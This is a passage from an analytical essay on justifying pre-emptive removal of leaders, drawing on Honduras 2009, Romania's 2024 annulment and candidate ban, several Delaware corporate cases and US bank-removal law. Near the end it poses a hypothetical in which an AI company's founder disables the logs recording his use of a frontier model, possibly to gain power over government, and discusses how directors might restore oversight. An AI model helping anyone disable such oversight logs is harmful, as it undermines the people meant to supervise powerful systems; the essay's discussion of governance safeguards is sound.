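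A lawful board vote also fails this test for a coup. OpenAI's directors were insiders who openly removed a chief executive, but they used a power that the company's rules gave them, and they were not part of a state. Secrecy and haste can make such a vote unfair or unwise without making it illegal. A closer parallel to Honduras would be something like directors forging Altman's resignation, or voting without a quorum and having guards keep him out of the building.

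Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes "self-coups", in which a leader already in office seizes powers the constitution does not allow, and they removed 52 such events from their list. If Zelaya had dissolved Congress and ruled by decree, as his opponents predicted, his action would not have been on the list. The exclusion is reasonable for researchers who want to study one kind of event at a time, but in ordinary argument it makes the word "coup" easier to apply to people who act early to remove a leader than to a leader who refuses to be bound by the rules.

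### Why the label sticks

Even a lawful early removal can look like a coup, partly because successful prevention leaves no harm to point to. The Honduran public saw soldiers send Zelaya into exile before his poll had taken place, and before he had dissolved Congress or begun a second term. Officials could have emphasized his disobedience, which was already on record. When they relied on what he was going to do, they were asking people to weigh the harm of a removal they had seen against a harm they could only imagine.

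The secrecy of Zelaya's removal makes it harder to justify. Police normally keep an arrest warrant quiet until they have made the arrest, and they had more reason than usual to do so because Zelaya had a crowd behind him. The Supreme Court released the charges two days after the arrest. But the embassy describes the whole decision to remove him as a secret process that took about 48 hours, and there was no comparable reason to keep Congress's part in it secret, since deputies had nothing to lose from a recorded vote once he was in custody.

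People also judge a removal by who benefits from it. Micheletti led the Congress that removed Zelaya and then took the presidency. In his favour, he was the lawful successor if the office was vacant, and he left after the scheduled election, which Porfirio Lobo won. But his government also had power over people who objected. The Inter-American Court's 2015 judgment concerned four judges whom the judiciary dismissed after the coup, all members of an association that had protested at the "situation of illegality".

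The defenders' stated purpose could do little to answer these suspicions. Powell and Thyne observe that coup leaders "almost inevitably" speak of promoting democracy and freedom, and they left motives out of their test of success because motives were so difficult to establish. If nearly every plotter makes the same claim as an honest official, the claim barely changes the probability that the speaker is honest. Conduct that sacrifices or risks something the speaker wants is better evidence. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing. In Honduras, Congress could have insisted on Zelaya's trial and accepted the risk that the court would acquit him.

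It also matters whether defenders of a removal give consistent reasons for it. The embassy listed seven arguments that defenders had used in various combinations, including that Zelaya had resigned, that Congress had deposed him, and that he had automatically ceased to be president months earlier. These are hard to believe together, since Congress can't depose someone who has already left office. Listeners could fairly suspect that the decision had come before the reasons.

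The legal scholar Ozan Varol has argued that a coup can nevertheless be good for democracy if an army overthrows an authoritarian ruler who has refused to give way to a popular uprising, then promptly holds free elections and hands over power. The political scientist Oisín Tansey has replied that coups often lead to more authoritarian rule, and that foreign governments can help the new rulers survive. Honduras is a poor example for Varol because Zelaya had won an election and large crowds turned out to welcome him back. Varol's argument is about rulers who are already authoritarian, so it does not support overthrowing an elected president because of what he might become.

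## Romania in 2024 and 2025: barring a candidate on intelligence evidence

On 6 December 2024, two days before the runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole presidential election. Three months later it upheld a decision to bar the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu, from the rerun. The court acted before Georgescu held power, whereas soldiers in Honduras removed a sitting president. No soldiers took part in Romania and the judges gave written reasons, but much of their evidence came from intelligence agencies, and outsiders could check only some of it.

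### Twelve days from the vote to the annulment

Georgescu, a far-right nationalist, ran as an independent and did not take part in televised debates. Polls in early November put him below 1%. On 24 November he came first with 22.94% of the vote, which qualified him for a runoff on 8 December against centre-right candidate Elena Lasconi.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) gives the dates that followed. On 28 November the country's defence council met to consider intelligence about the election. It announced that cyberattacks had aimed to influence the vote and that one candidate had received preferential treatment on TikTok, but the intelligence stayed secret. On 2 December the Constitutional Court, which had ordered a recount after a losing candidate complained, confirmed the first-round result. In Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t*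 (2024), the legal scholar Bianca Selejan-Gutan points out that the judges relied on the recount and never asked to see the council's papers.

President Klaus Iohannis declassified the papers on 4 December. The next evening the court announced that it would consider new complaints only after the runoff. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting, it took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the election.

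The judges gave two main reasons, both concerning a candidate they did not name. Online material promoting this candidate lacked the markings that the law requires on electoral advertising, and social media algorithms had spread it heavily, which misled voters and put the other candidates at a disadvantage. The candidate had also declared no campaign spending, which the intelligence papers contradicted. The court ordered the whole process to start again and left Iohannis in office until a successor took the oath.

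The authorities created part of the urgency themselves. The defence council considered the papers eight days before the judges ruled, but Iohannis released them only two days before the ruling. If he had released them at once, or the judges had asked for them, Georgescu could have had a week to answer.

### What the intelligence documents alleged

Iohannis released papers from several agencies. Rogal and Gurban (2024) count them as five reports in *Declassified Romanian intelligence suggests 'state actor' behind Georgescu's campaign*. Two notes by the domestic intelligence service contain the most specific allegations about Georgescu's campaign.

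The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 were created in 2016 and had been almost inactive until 11 November. Organisers used a Telegram channel to tell supporters what to post and how to get around TikTok's checks. TikTok confirmed that one user, Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts promoting Georgescu.

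The second note, the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), concerns more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. Officials thought the scale and methods of the attacks pointed to a state-sponsored attacker, but acknowledged that they had no "clear data on the attacker or on the impact on the electoral process". They also wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the TikTok accounts, without naming the state or giving their grounds. They recorded TikTok's view that the accounts basically belonged to coordinated volunteers.

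Neither note contains evidence that Georgescu took money or instructions from a foreign state, or that he knew about Peșchir's payments. The evidence about Georgescu himself suggests only that he broke campaign rules. Election officials found that none of his posts carried the required identification code, and he had declared no spending. That declaration may have been accurate, since he would have spent nothing himself if Peșchir paid influencers without telling him. The judges reasonably doubted that such a large campaign had cost nothing, but nobody had shown what Georgescu knew about the payments.

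Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), which is sympathetic to Georgescu, examines the papers one by one. It objects that the service never explained how it counted 25,000 accounts or what made an account part of the network. The objection is fair, since TikTok's figures in the same note are far smaller. TikTok found 76 accounts that existed only to promote Georgescu, and said that other accounts using the same hashtag belonged to real people who posted voluntarily.

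The article also says that Iohannis published only an extract from the note by the foreign intelligence service, the agency best placed to identify a foreign government's involvement. Brussels Signal says the rest probably clears Georgescu, but that is a guess, and his opponents could just as easily guess the opposite.

One part of the case weakened two weeks after the annulment. According to Brussels Signal, the tax agency found on 20 December that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the hashtag campaigns. The interior ministry had compared that campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine. If the tax agency was right, officials had mistaken a rival party's marketing for a possible sign of foreign interference.

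### The grounds for the ban

The annulment itself did not prevent Georgescu from standing again. He registered for the rerun on 7 March 2025, and two days later the Central Electoral Bureau rejected his candidacy by 10 votes out of 14, according to I.Ghe. (2025), in *2025 presidential elections*. The Constitutional Court upheld the rejection unanimously on 11 March. Some polls had shown him as the favourite, and the Polish research institute PISM thought he could have won in the first round (*Tensions Build in Romania after Leading Candidate Blocked from Presidential Election Re-Run*, 2025).

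The bureau barred Georgescu on the basis of an October 2024 ruling in which the Constitutional Court had excluded another far-right candidate, Diana Șoșoacă. It did not use any of the grounds for disqualification in Romania's electoral law, such as an unexpired record of imprisonment for a deliberate crime. In the Șoșoacă case, the judges reasoned that a president swears to respect the constitution and defend democracy, so a candidate must already meet both conditions when registering. The bureau held that Georgescu had broken the electoral rules and so failed to defend democracy, and that the annulment had implicitly settled the matter.

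The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.7 din 11 martie 2025* (2025), which upheld the ban, sets out the objections to it. Georgescu argued that the December ruling neither named him nor described anything he had done or said against the constitution. He added that if it disqualified him now, it would disqualify him for life. Another complainant, Elena Radu, argued that nobody can break an oath before taking it, and that no law allowed such an "anticipated" penalty.

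The judges also had to explain why the bureau could apply this test, because in October they had reserved it for themselves. They answered that they had passed the task to the bureau in their December ruling, when they called for new candidacies and a fair campaign "by reference to constitutional principles and values". Few people could have understood the phrase that way beforehand.

The ban needed stronger evidence than the annulment. The annulment partly resembled a provisional suspension, because if the judges were wrong about Georgescu, voters could still elect him in May. The ban removed that chance, so W, the harm of acting wrongly, was larger. The ban also targeted one person, so it required proof of what he had done. Yet the bureau based it on the December findings, which the judges had made in two days without hearing from him. Georgescu could submit arguments in March, but by then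 the bureau and the court were treating the main facts as settled.

### Who objected, and the case for acting at once

Georgescu and two far-right parties called the annulment a judicial coup, PISM (2024) reports. It was not a coup under the standard academic definition, because Georgescu had not yet taken office. The charge still appealed to people who considered who had gained from the annulment. Iohannis, who released the papers, stayed on past the end of his term. Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, who called the annulment "the only correct solution", had finished third, and the ruling cancelled the result that had eliminated him.

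Lasconi had an interest too, since she lost her place in the runoff. But she was Georgescu's opponent, so sympathy for him cannot explain why she called the ruling "illegal and illegitimate". The US State Department at first expressed confidence in Romania's institutions, but the Trump administration later criticised the annulment. PISM complained that the administration had ignored information about abuses by Georgescu's campaign. According to OSW (2025), another Polish research centre, the ban itself drew no large protests and, at first, no American comment.

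Radu Cornea gives the fullest defence in *Romanian Militant Democracy in Action* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Militant democracy is the idea that a democracy may restrict people who would use its freedoms to destroy it. Cornea argues that continuing an election corrupted by fraud would have done structural damage to the constitutional order. Romania's president commands the armed forces, heads the defence council and appoints three of the Constitutional Court's nine judges. If Georgescu had won the runoff, he would have gained influence over some of the institutions that might later have had to act against him. Cornea also recalls the rigged election of 1946, after which Romania's communists took control and abolished the monarchy.

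Selejan-Gutan describes the president's powers as rather limited and the office as important mainly for its symbolic value. On that view, M, the harm of failing to act, was smaller than Cornea supposes.

Even Cornea has doubts about the eligibility test from the Șoșoacă case, on which the ban relied. He calls the reasoning "fairly byzantine" and warns that a compliant court could use such broad criteria to exclude democratic opponents. This breadth is a serious weakness in a triggering standard. Because "defending democracy" doesn't specify any particular act, a candidate cannot know in advance how to comply, and a future government could easily use the phrase against its critics.

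The court also had less drastic options in December. It could have let the runoff go ahead and examined the complaints before confirming the result, as it had announced on 5 December. Iohannis's term ran until 21 December, which left almost two weeks for a hearing. But if Georgescu had won, the judges would have had to overturn the election of a president, which might have provoked a far stronger reaction than stopping a runoff. Postponing the runoff by a few weeks would have avoided that. The court's power to order a postponement was uncertain, but so was its power to annul the election without a complaint, and it was willing to extend Iohannis's term by months.

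### The Venice Commission's standards

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission, the council's advisory body on constitutional law, when a court may annul an election. The commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), dated 27 January, sets out the conditions but does not judge the Romanian ruling. The conditions are strict enough to serve as a test of what happened in Romania.

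Annulment should be a last resort. The court must clearly establish facts that prove irregularities significant enough that they may have changed the outcome. The commission thought it too demanding to require proof that they did change it. In some countries, apparently including Romania, the test is whether irregularities more likely than not affected the result. The harm from annulling must also be smaller than the harm from accepting a flawed result, which is close to the comparison of W and M in the threshold formula.

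When a court acts on its own initiative, nobody else carries the burden of proof, so the judges must show what evidence they used and why it convinced them. They must also identify which rule someone broke, because success on social media is not an offence. Georgescu's rise in the polls could reflect lawful popularity as well as unmarked advertising, and only the advertising could count against the result.

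The commission wrote that such decisions "must not be based solely on classified intelligence", which judges may use only as context. Otherwise outsiders could not verify the decision. It also held that people who lose a mandate must be able to submit evidence and arguments, even when the court starts the case itself.

| What the commission asks for | The annulment of 6 December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Precise violations and evidence | Kinds of violation, attributed to an unnamed candidate |
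| Reasons why the result may have changed | A finding that misleading promotion had distorted the vote |
| More than classified intelligence | Declassified notes, with their sources and some passages still secret |
| A chance for those affected to respond | None, according to Georgescu |

The ruling met the wording of the third standard better than its purpose. The notes were no longer classified when the judges used them, but they consisted largely of an intelligence agency's conclusions. Readers could see that the agency believed there was a network of 25,000 accounts, but could not check the number. On the fourth standard, the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH concluded in *Venice Commission* that the annulment had breached the standards on procedural rights, and that conclusion is hard to rebut.

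According to the commission, most member states let a candidate whose violations caused an annulment stand in the repeat election, although a criminal conviction can lead to disqualification. Romania excluded Georgescu from its repeat election without a criminal conviction.

Georgescu took the annulment to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining that he had been unable to refute the accusations. The court declared the case inadmissible in February 2025 because the right to free elections he relied on applies to elections to the legislature, and Romania's president is not part of it. The judges did not examine the evidence, so their decision supports neither side on the facts.

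### Whether later proof can justify an earlier decision

Prosecutors opened a criminal case against Georgescu on 26 February 2025, less than two weeks before the ban. International IDEA's *Romania* (2025) lists undermining the constitutional order among the charges, and Cornea mentions false statements about campaign spending and assets.

The constitutional charge against Georgescu reached trial in 2026. His co-defendants are Horațiu Potra, a former mercenary leader, and 20 others. The High Court cleared the case for trial on 6 August (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*), and proceedings opened at the Bucharest Court of Appeal on 9 September. After a postponement, they resumed on 28 September, with no verdict yet (Nistor and Stoian, 2026, *Nou termen în dosarul de tentativă de lovitură de stat*). A week earlier, police had picked Georgescu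 up in traffic in connection with a third criminal case (Ionescu, 2026, *În ce dosare penale mai este vizat Călin Georgescu*).

Prosecutors allege that Georgescu and Potra discussed a plan for people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent. *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (Mediafax, 2026) dates the alleged discussion to immediately after the annulment. Even if the court convicts them, the plan cannot show that the first round was unfair, because it came later and may have been a reaction to the ruling. It would show that Georgescu was dangerous, which is relevant to the ban, but the bureau did not base the ban on it.

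Suppose instead that prosecutors proved that something had happened before the vote, such as hidden foreign funding. The judges' suspicion would have been correct, but their decision would be no better supported by what they knew in December 2024. Likewise, if an investigator later finds out which of the ten leaders in the earlier example was dangerous, the board that removed that leader was luckier than the other nine boards but reasoned no better. If later proof could excuse thin evidence, people would also be encouraged to act first and look for evidence afterwards, when the accused has lost power and those who acted may control the investigation.

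The commission accepts that a court may reopen a confirmed election result if proof of manipulation emerges late. By the same reasoning, later evidence in a candidate's favour should reopen the decision to ban them. Later evidence also shows how reliable the original sources were, and so how much weight to give their next warning.

The case is harder when officials already had evidence they could not show. If the unpublished part of the foreign intelligence note contained solid proof, the officials who had read it had better grounds than the public realised. That proof could help justify the annulment only if the judges had read it too, and the judges cited the declassified papers. A sealed record, with a date and a list of its readers, would let people distinguish such proof from material gathered afterwards.

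### Evidence that deciders cannot publish

Intelligence agencies can have good reasons for secrecy. If they explain how they traced a network of accounts, the organisers of the next one will know what to avoid. Company directors can also have good reasons to keep trade secrets, security flaws and the identities of confidential sources on their staff secret. OpenAI's directors said little about Altman partly to protect Murati.

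Secret evidence tends to look stronger than it is to the people who hold it, because nobody who might know an innocent explanation has seen it. Suppose directors conclude from a confidential file that there is a 30% chance a leader will do harm, and that in a third of such cases the allegations collapse once the accused can answer them. If the directors have not allowed for this, and no other danger remains when the allegations collapse, the true figure is 20%. The National Liberals reportedly paid for the hashtag campaign, which is the kind of explanation a hearing might have brought out.

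The commission's rule that intelligence may serve only as context suggests using secret material to find evidence that others can see. An agency may be unable to reveal who told it about payments to influencers, but a prosecutor can obtain the payment records. If an employee tells directors in confidence that an executive misreported a safety review, the directors can ask for the review's files and later cite those without mentioning the employee.

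Sometimes no such evidence exists, or it is too sensitive to publish. The deciders can then tell the accused the substance of the allegations and let a reviewer independent of both sides read the whole file. The reviewer can publish which facts the file supports and how strongly, though outsiders still have to trust the reviewer, as they did with WilmerHale's summary at OpenAI. If this is impossible too, the deciders have reason to choose a measure that expires automatically, such as a 30-day suspension, and to renew it only if they can produce evidence that others can check.

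## Delaware courts: when directors may act first against a controlling shareholder

Georgescu could not answer the evidence against him before Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election. Directors of Delaware companies who act early against a controlling shareholder they fear usually have to defend their evidence before a judge, while the other side's lawyers question their witnesses. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their directors wherever the business operates. The state's Court of Chancery hears these disputes without a jury, and its judges have explained in some detail what directors need to know before they act.

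### Why control changes the problem

A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Some shares carry extra votes, so a shareholder can control a company without owning most of it. The newspaper owner Conrad Black held about 73% of the votes at Hollinger International but only about 15% of the equity. A controller can often replace directors or rewrite the company's bylaws by signing a document, without waiting for a shareholders' meeting. Directors who fear a controller may therefore have to act before the controller learns of their plans, and before they have all the evidence they want.

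A chief executive who does not control the company cannot dismiss its board. The business judgment rule normally protects directors who remove such an executive. It presumes that they were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, a judge asks only whether the decision was rational, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2024). Such directors do not have to prove wrongdoing, and OpenAI's did not have to when they dismissed Altman.

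Directors who interfere with a controller's votes are taking power from an owner to whom they also owe duties. They might be protecting the other shareholders or their own jobs.

### Katy Industries: a power that the court left open

The Carroll family held about half the votes in Katy Industries, and in March 1993 it offered to buy out the other shareholders at $25.75 a share. An outside group led by the investment firm Pensler later offered $27.80 for all shares, including the family's, but the family would not sell. Pensler therefore asked the board for an option to buy new stock. Using it would have cut the family's share of the votes from 50.6% to about 40%, letting the other shareholders outvote it. Lawyers advising a committee of Katy's directors wrote an opinion that did not settle whether the option was legal, and the board refused to grant it. Some shareholders then asked the court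 to order the board to grant the option.

In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to order Katy's directors to dilute the controlling family's votes to clear the way for Pensler's higher bid. Pensler was offering to buy control of the company, which usually costs extra, while the family already had control and was bidding only for the remaining shares. Allen reasoned that the higher bid therefore did not show that the family's offer was unfair. The family had no duty to sell, and he saw no sign that it was exploiting anyone. He concluded that the directors would have breached their own duties if they had diluted the family's votes for this purpose.

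Allen nevertheless thought a board might be able to dilute a controller's stake in a different case. The directors would have to act in good faith and reasonably believe that the controller was abusing its power and exploiting the minority shareholders, or threatening to. They would bear "a heavy burden" in justifying what they did.

These remarks did not decide the case, so they gave boards only weak support for acting first. They mattered because Allen included threatened abuse, so directors might not have to wait for the harm. He also limited the kind of harm that counts. A controller who refuses a price that other shareholders would like is selfish, but has not breached any duty to them.

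### Hollinger: a documented record of misconduct

Hollinger International owned the Chicago Sun-Times, The Daily Telegraph in London and The Jerusalem Post. In May 2003 Tweedy Browne, a large shareholder, demanded an inquiry into more than $70 million that Black and other executives had received, supposedly for promising not to compete with buyers of the company's newspapers. The outside directors at the time of the payments had allowed them, so Hollinger gave the inquiry to three directors who had joined since.

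By late October those three had found that the company had paid $15.6 million to Black and three other executives without proper authorisation, and another $16.55 million to Hollinger Inc., the holding company through which Black controlled it. The four executives had received $5.5 million in backdated cheques for agreeing not to compete with one of Hollinger's own subsidiaries, an arrangement that was very hard to explain innocently.

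The directors wrote to the executives on 6 November, asking for proof that anyone had approved the payments, and Black's lawyer replied four days later. On 15 November Black signed an agreement to resign as chief executive and repay the money. Under the agreement, he would stay on as chairman, lead a search for a deal that would benefit all the shareholders, and not sell the holding company except in narrow circumstances. But he had contacted the Barclay brothers, British businessmen who wanted the Telegraph, on 11 November, and in January 2004 he announced a sale of the holding company to them.

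When the board began to consider its defences, Black used his votes to change the bylaws to require every director's consent, including his own, for any significant decision. A committee of directors treated the change as invalid and adopted a rights plan, or poison pill, conditional on a court's approval. The plan would let the other shareholders buy stock at a discount if anyone acquired more than 19.9% of the company, making such an acquisition prohibitively expensive.

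In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied a test from *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case. Directors who take a defensive measure must show that they identified a threat to the company after a reasonable investigation, and that their response was proportionate to it. After a three-day trial, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine struck down the bylaws, blocked the sale and upheld the rights plan.

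Black's lawyers challenged the investigation by questioning the directors on how the rights plan worked, and some directors could not describe its features accurately. Strine was satisfied that they understood the basics, since they had received a detailed presentation on such plans earlier that month. He also considered that Black's conduct had left them less time to deliberate. This seems fair, because otherwise a controller could defeat any defence by rushing the directors and then complaining that they had hurried.

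Strine was stricter about the threat. He relied on only one, that the sale would wreck the search Black had promised to lead. One of the directors' advisers also feared that Black would move the sale proceeds to countries where the company could not recover them. Strine called this fear "not irrational" but thought it a poor reason for a poison pill, because the company could ask a court to seize the assets. The directors also worried that Black was using a loophole to avoid sharing the sale premium with public shareholders, but Strine doubted that this would have been enough by itself.

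The rights plan was proportionate to that threat partly because it did not immediately dilute anyone. It also left the holding company free to elect a new board, and the directors could no longer justify the plan once the search was over.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision on 19 April 2005, according to Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005). Lawyers have been careful about generalising from it. Morton and Reilly, in *A Note of Caution*, emphasise its "unique facts", and Strine wrote that a controller's freedom to sell would ordinarily prevail. Black had broken a signed agreement and misled the board, and the directors could prove both. The ruling is good authority for boards with similar evidence, but it gives little indication of how much less evidence would be enough.

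### CBS: the controller may move first

Shari Redstone controlled almost 80% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS through her family's company, National Amusements, which owned about 10% of CBS's equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, another company she controlled. On 13 May 2018 a committee of five independent directors decided that the merger would be bad for the other shareholders. They feared that Redstone would replace the board and force it through.

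The committee proposed a dividend of voting shares that would cut Redstone's votes to 17% without changing anyone's economic stake. The board would vote on it that Thursday, and it would take effect only if the courts allowed it. On Monday the committee asked the Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering in the meantime.

About an hour before the hearing on Wednesday, National Amusements told the court that it had changed the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve a dividend at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. Three of the 14 directors were its nominees, so it could block the plan. Chancellor Andre Bouchard ordered a pause, saying it was only to preserve his jurisdiction while he considered the matter (Associated Press, 2018). On Thursday he lifted the pause and refused the committee's request.

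The Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018) lists what an applicant for this kind of emergency order must show:

- a claim that is not frivolous
- imminent harm that no later remedy could repair
- greater hardship without the order than the other side would suffer with it

The committee easily met the standard for a claim. It alleged that Redstone had talked, without the board's authority, to possible replacements for the chief executive, had told the head of a potential buyer not to bid for CBS, and had refused to let independent shareholders vote on the merger. These allegations were untested, but the directors' sworn statements were enough at this stage. Bouchard also thought the last-minute bylaw weakened Redstone's argument that the directors' fears were speculative.

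The committee failed because the judge thought the court could repair the harm afterwards. If Redstone removed directors improperly, imposed an invalid bylaw or pushed through an unfair merger, the court could reverse it or order compensation. Earlier cases also favoured letting a controller act first. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), directors had hidden a plan to destroy a controller's voting power, and the court held that he was entitled to know about it in time to dismiss them.

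Bouchard recognised that this rule is awkward. If directors must warn a controller who can then remove them, it is hard to see how they could ever use the power that Allen left open. Bouchard thought one could argue for giving boards "breathing space" to deliberate, but he had one day to rule and did not decide the question.

Still, there are good reasons for the rule. Buyers of CBS shares could know that the company had a controller, and if boards didn't have to notify a controller before acting, a self-interested board could take a company from its owner by calling her dangerous. But notice also protects abusive controllers. The courts rely on reviewing the controller's conduct afterwards, which works if a court can undo the harm.

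Bouchard did not decide whether the dividend was lawful. CBS immediately announced it would go ahead with the board vote, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Denies CBS Request for TRO in Redstone Case*. The parties had settled by the time *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) analysed the ruling that October. The case therefore leaves open whether the committee's evidence was strong enough to justify diluting Redstone.

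### Sears Hometown: a controller who feared the directors

In a 2019 dispute at the retailer Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, the controlling shareholder feared harm from the directors' plans. The investor Edward Lampert held most of the votes in the company, whose Hometown shops were losing money and whose Outlet shops had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate all the Hometown shops in eight weeks and keep Outlet. Its advisers valued the company under this plan at up to $9.58 a share, when the shares were trading at around $2. Lampert thought the liquidation would be a disaster and offered $2.25 a share for the whole company. The committee asked for $9.50 and said it would begin the liquidation on 15 April if they had no deal.

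On 15 April Lampert changed the bylaws to require 90% of the board to approve the liquidation in two votes at least 30 business days apart. He also removed two of the committee's three members. Other shareholders later sued him.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that a controller who votes to change the status quo must not harm the company intentionally or through gross negligence. To judge whether Lampert had met that duty, Laster used enhanced scrutiny, the broader form of the *Unocal* test that courts already applied to directors. Lampert had to prove that he acted in good faith after a reasonable investigation and chose a reasonable means.

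Lampert had no written analysis of the liquidation plan. Laster weighed that but believed Lampert's testimony. Lampert had spent decades investing in retail and had lived through the bankruptcies of Kmart and Sears's parent company. He had put his objections to the managers and their financial adviser, who had no answers. He looked through the company's files for an analysis that supported the committee's optimism and found none.

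Laster also found that Lampert was right about the liquidation plan. The managers had assumed they would recover the full cost of the inventory and face no significant claims from the independent dealers who ran the shops. At trial the committee's lawyer acknowledged the plan could have led to more than 400 separate arbitrations. The new bylaw restricted only the liquidation, and Lampert had left most of the board in place. Laster thought removing one director might have been enough, but Lampert only had to choose from a range of reasonable options.

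The court was fairly generous in accepting Lampert's investigation, much of which consisted of his own experience. The result also depended heavily on the judge finding him credible, which few people who act early can count on.

Lampert still lost part of the case. After removing the two directors, he negotiated with the one remaining committee member and bought out the other shareholders. Laster found the price unfair, partly because the earlier intervention had tilted the negotiations in Lampert's favour, and awarded damages of $18.3 million. Lampert was justified in stopping the liquidation, but that did not entitle him to profit from the advantage it gave him in the negotiations. In Honduras, Micheletti also benefited from a removal he called necessary, since it made him president.

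Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* points out that Laster did not decide how closely a court would examine a controller who makes such a change on a "clear day", when there is no threat in sight.

### A specific threat, a reasonable investigation and a proportionate measure

Under *Unocal* and enhanced scrutiny, the directors who acted bear the burden of proof. They must show that they honestly believed there was a particular threat, had reasonable grounds for that belief after investigating, and responded proportionately. They do not have to prove that the controller would have done the harm. The two-level standard that some criminal courts use for dangerous offenders works in much the same way.

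Directors can justify their action only by a threat they had in mind when they acted. Laster, quoting an earlier ruling, wrote that people cannot rely on "threats that they never identified or beliefs they did not hold". Evidence found later will not justify a decision made on a hunch, so dated minutes setting out the board's reasons are valuable.

How much investigation is reasonable depends on the time available. The three Hollinger directors spent about three months investigating the payments, while the Sears Hometown board set up a committee that adopted the rights plan five days later. In both of the successful cases, those who acted had first put their concerns to the other side. Black's lawyer replied to the questions about the payments, and the Sears Hometown managers had the chance to defend their plan. OpenAI's directors never put their allegations to Altman, which would have been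 hard to defend if the law had required them to meet this test.

Proportionality and the threshold formula both favour the milder measure. Strine's reasoning suggests also checking whether another remedy better fits the particular fear. A board worried that a leader will hide money should ask a court to freeze the money before trying to take away the leader's votes.

### The 2025 changes to Delaware law

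In March 2025, Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, an act that changed the law on business deals involving a controlling shareholder. The state's Supreme Court upheld it on 27 February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that most such deals are now safe from challenge if either an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders approves them. The case law had required both. Deals that take a company private, like Lampert's buyout, do not qualify for this looser rule.

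These provisions do not cover when directors may dilute a controller or adopt a rights plan, so the tests in the four rulings appear to stand. The act may still indirectly strengthen directors' argument for acting early. Bouchard refused to help the CBS directors because a court could deal with an unfair merger later, and that remedy is narrower now that one form of approval protects more mergers. The effect is probably small, since a committee filled with the controller's allies should not count as independent.

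### A founder who controls an AI company

Suppose the founder of a frontier AI company is its chief executive and holds 60% of the votes. An engineer tells the directors that the founder has ordered staff to switch off the logs recording how the founder uses the company's most capable model. The directors fear that the founder is preparing to use the model to gain power over the government.

The directors could suspend the founder as chief executive, and a court would probably defer to that decision. Black negotiated with Hollinger's directors partly because he knew they could strip him of his offices before he could remove them. But the founder could replace the board and be back in charge the same day. To prevent that, the directors would have to restrict the founder's votes and satisfy the stricter test.

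A prediction that the founder will seize power is too speculative to count as a specific threat, but the directors can check whether the founder has already disabled the records that the board uses to supervise the model. They could ask the engineer for the written instructions, have someone independent examine the system, and then ask the founder for an explanation. If they feared that the founder would destroy evidence, they could copy it before asking.

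A proportionate measure would probably be much milder than the dilution CBS planned. The directors could restore the logs, give more than one person control over access to the model, and ask a court to bar the founder for a few weeks from replacing the investigating directors. Hollinger's directors had some similar protection. Under an order agreed with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, a special monitor could go to court to protect their investigation if Black interfered with it. The order was to last only until the investigation ended.

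The founder's lawyers could cite Bouchard's ruling that a controller may act first. The directors would have a good answer, because that ruling assumed a court could remedy the harm afterwards, and no court could be confident of reversing a seizure of government power. But the directors would also have to show that the harm was "imminent and genuine, as opposed to speculative", which would be the weakest part of their case.

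Financial harm is difficult for Delaware judges to assess, but easier than the danger posed by an AI system. In the Sears Hometown case, the two sides' experts valued the company at $9.38 and $2.77 a share. Laster did not fully accept either figure, but he could use the price a buyer had paid for the Outlet shops. The danger of an AI system has no market price, so a judge would have to choose between rival technical experts without such a check.

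The directors would also have to explain whose harm they were preventing. Laster said directors should promote the company's long-term value, within the law, for the benefit of its owners. An illegal attempt to seize power would threaten that value, so the directors could act against it. It would be harder to justify acting against a lawful but reckless research project that put the public at risk but promised large profits, unless the charter also gave the company a public purpose. Bouchard accepted that a court should consider harm to the public, at least when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

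Delaware's judges rule fast enough to stop most mergers. Bouchard ruled three days after the CBS directors filed their complaint, and Strine decided the Hollinger case, after a full trial, about a month after the committee adopted its rights plan. But a founder with unrestricted access could copy a model or change its instructions within hours, so the directors would have to restore the logs and limit that access before a judge had read their complaint.

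## Bank regulation: written tests for suspending and removing executives

American bank regulators can suspend a bank's chief executive on their own authority and defend the decision in court afterwards, whereas Delaware directors usually need a judge's help to restrain a controlling shareholder. Section 1818(e) of title 12 of the United States Code gives regulators this power. It comes close to a complete triggering standard because it specifies which facts permit removal, who must establish them, and how the executive can respond.

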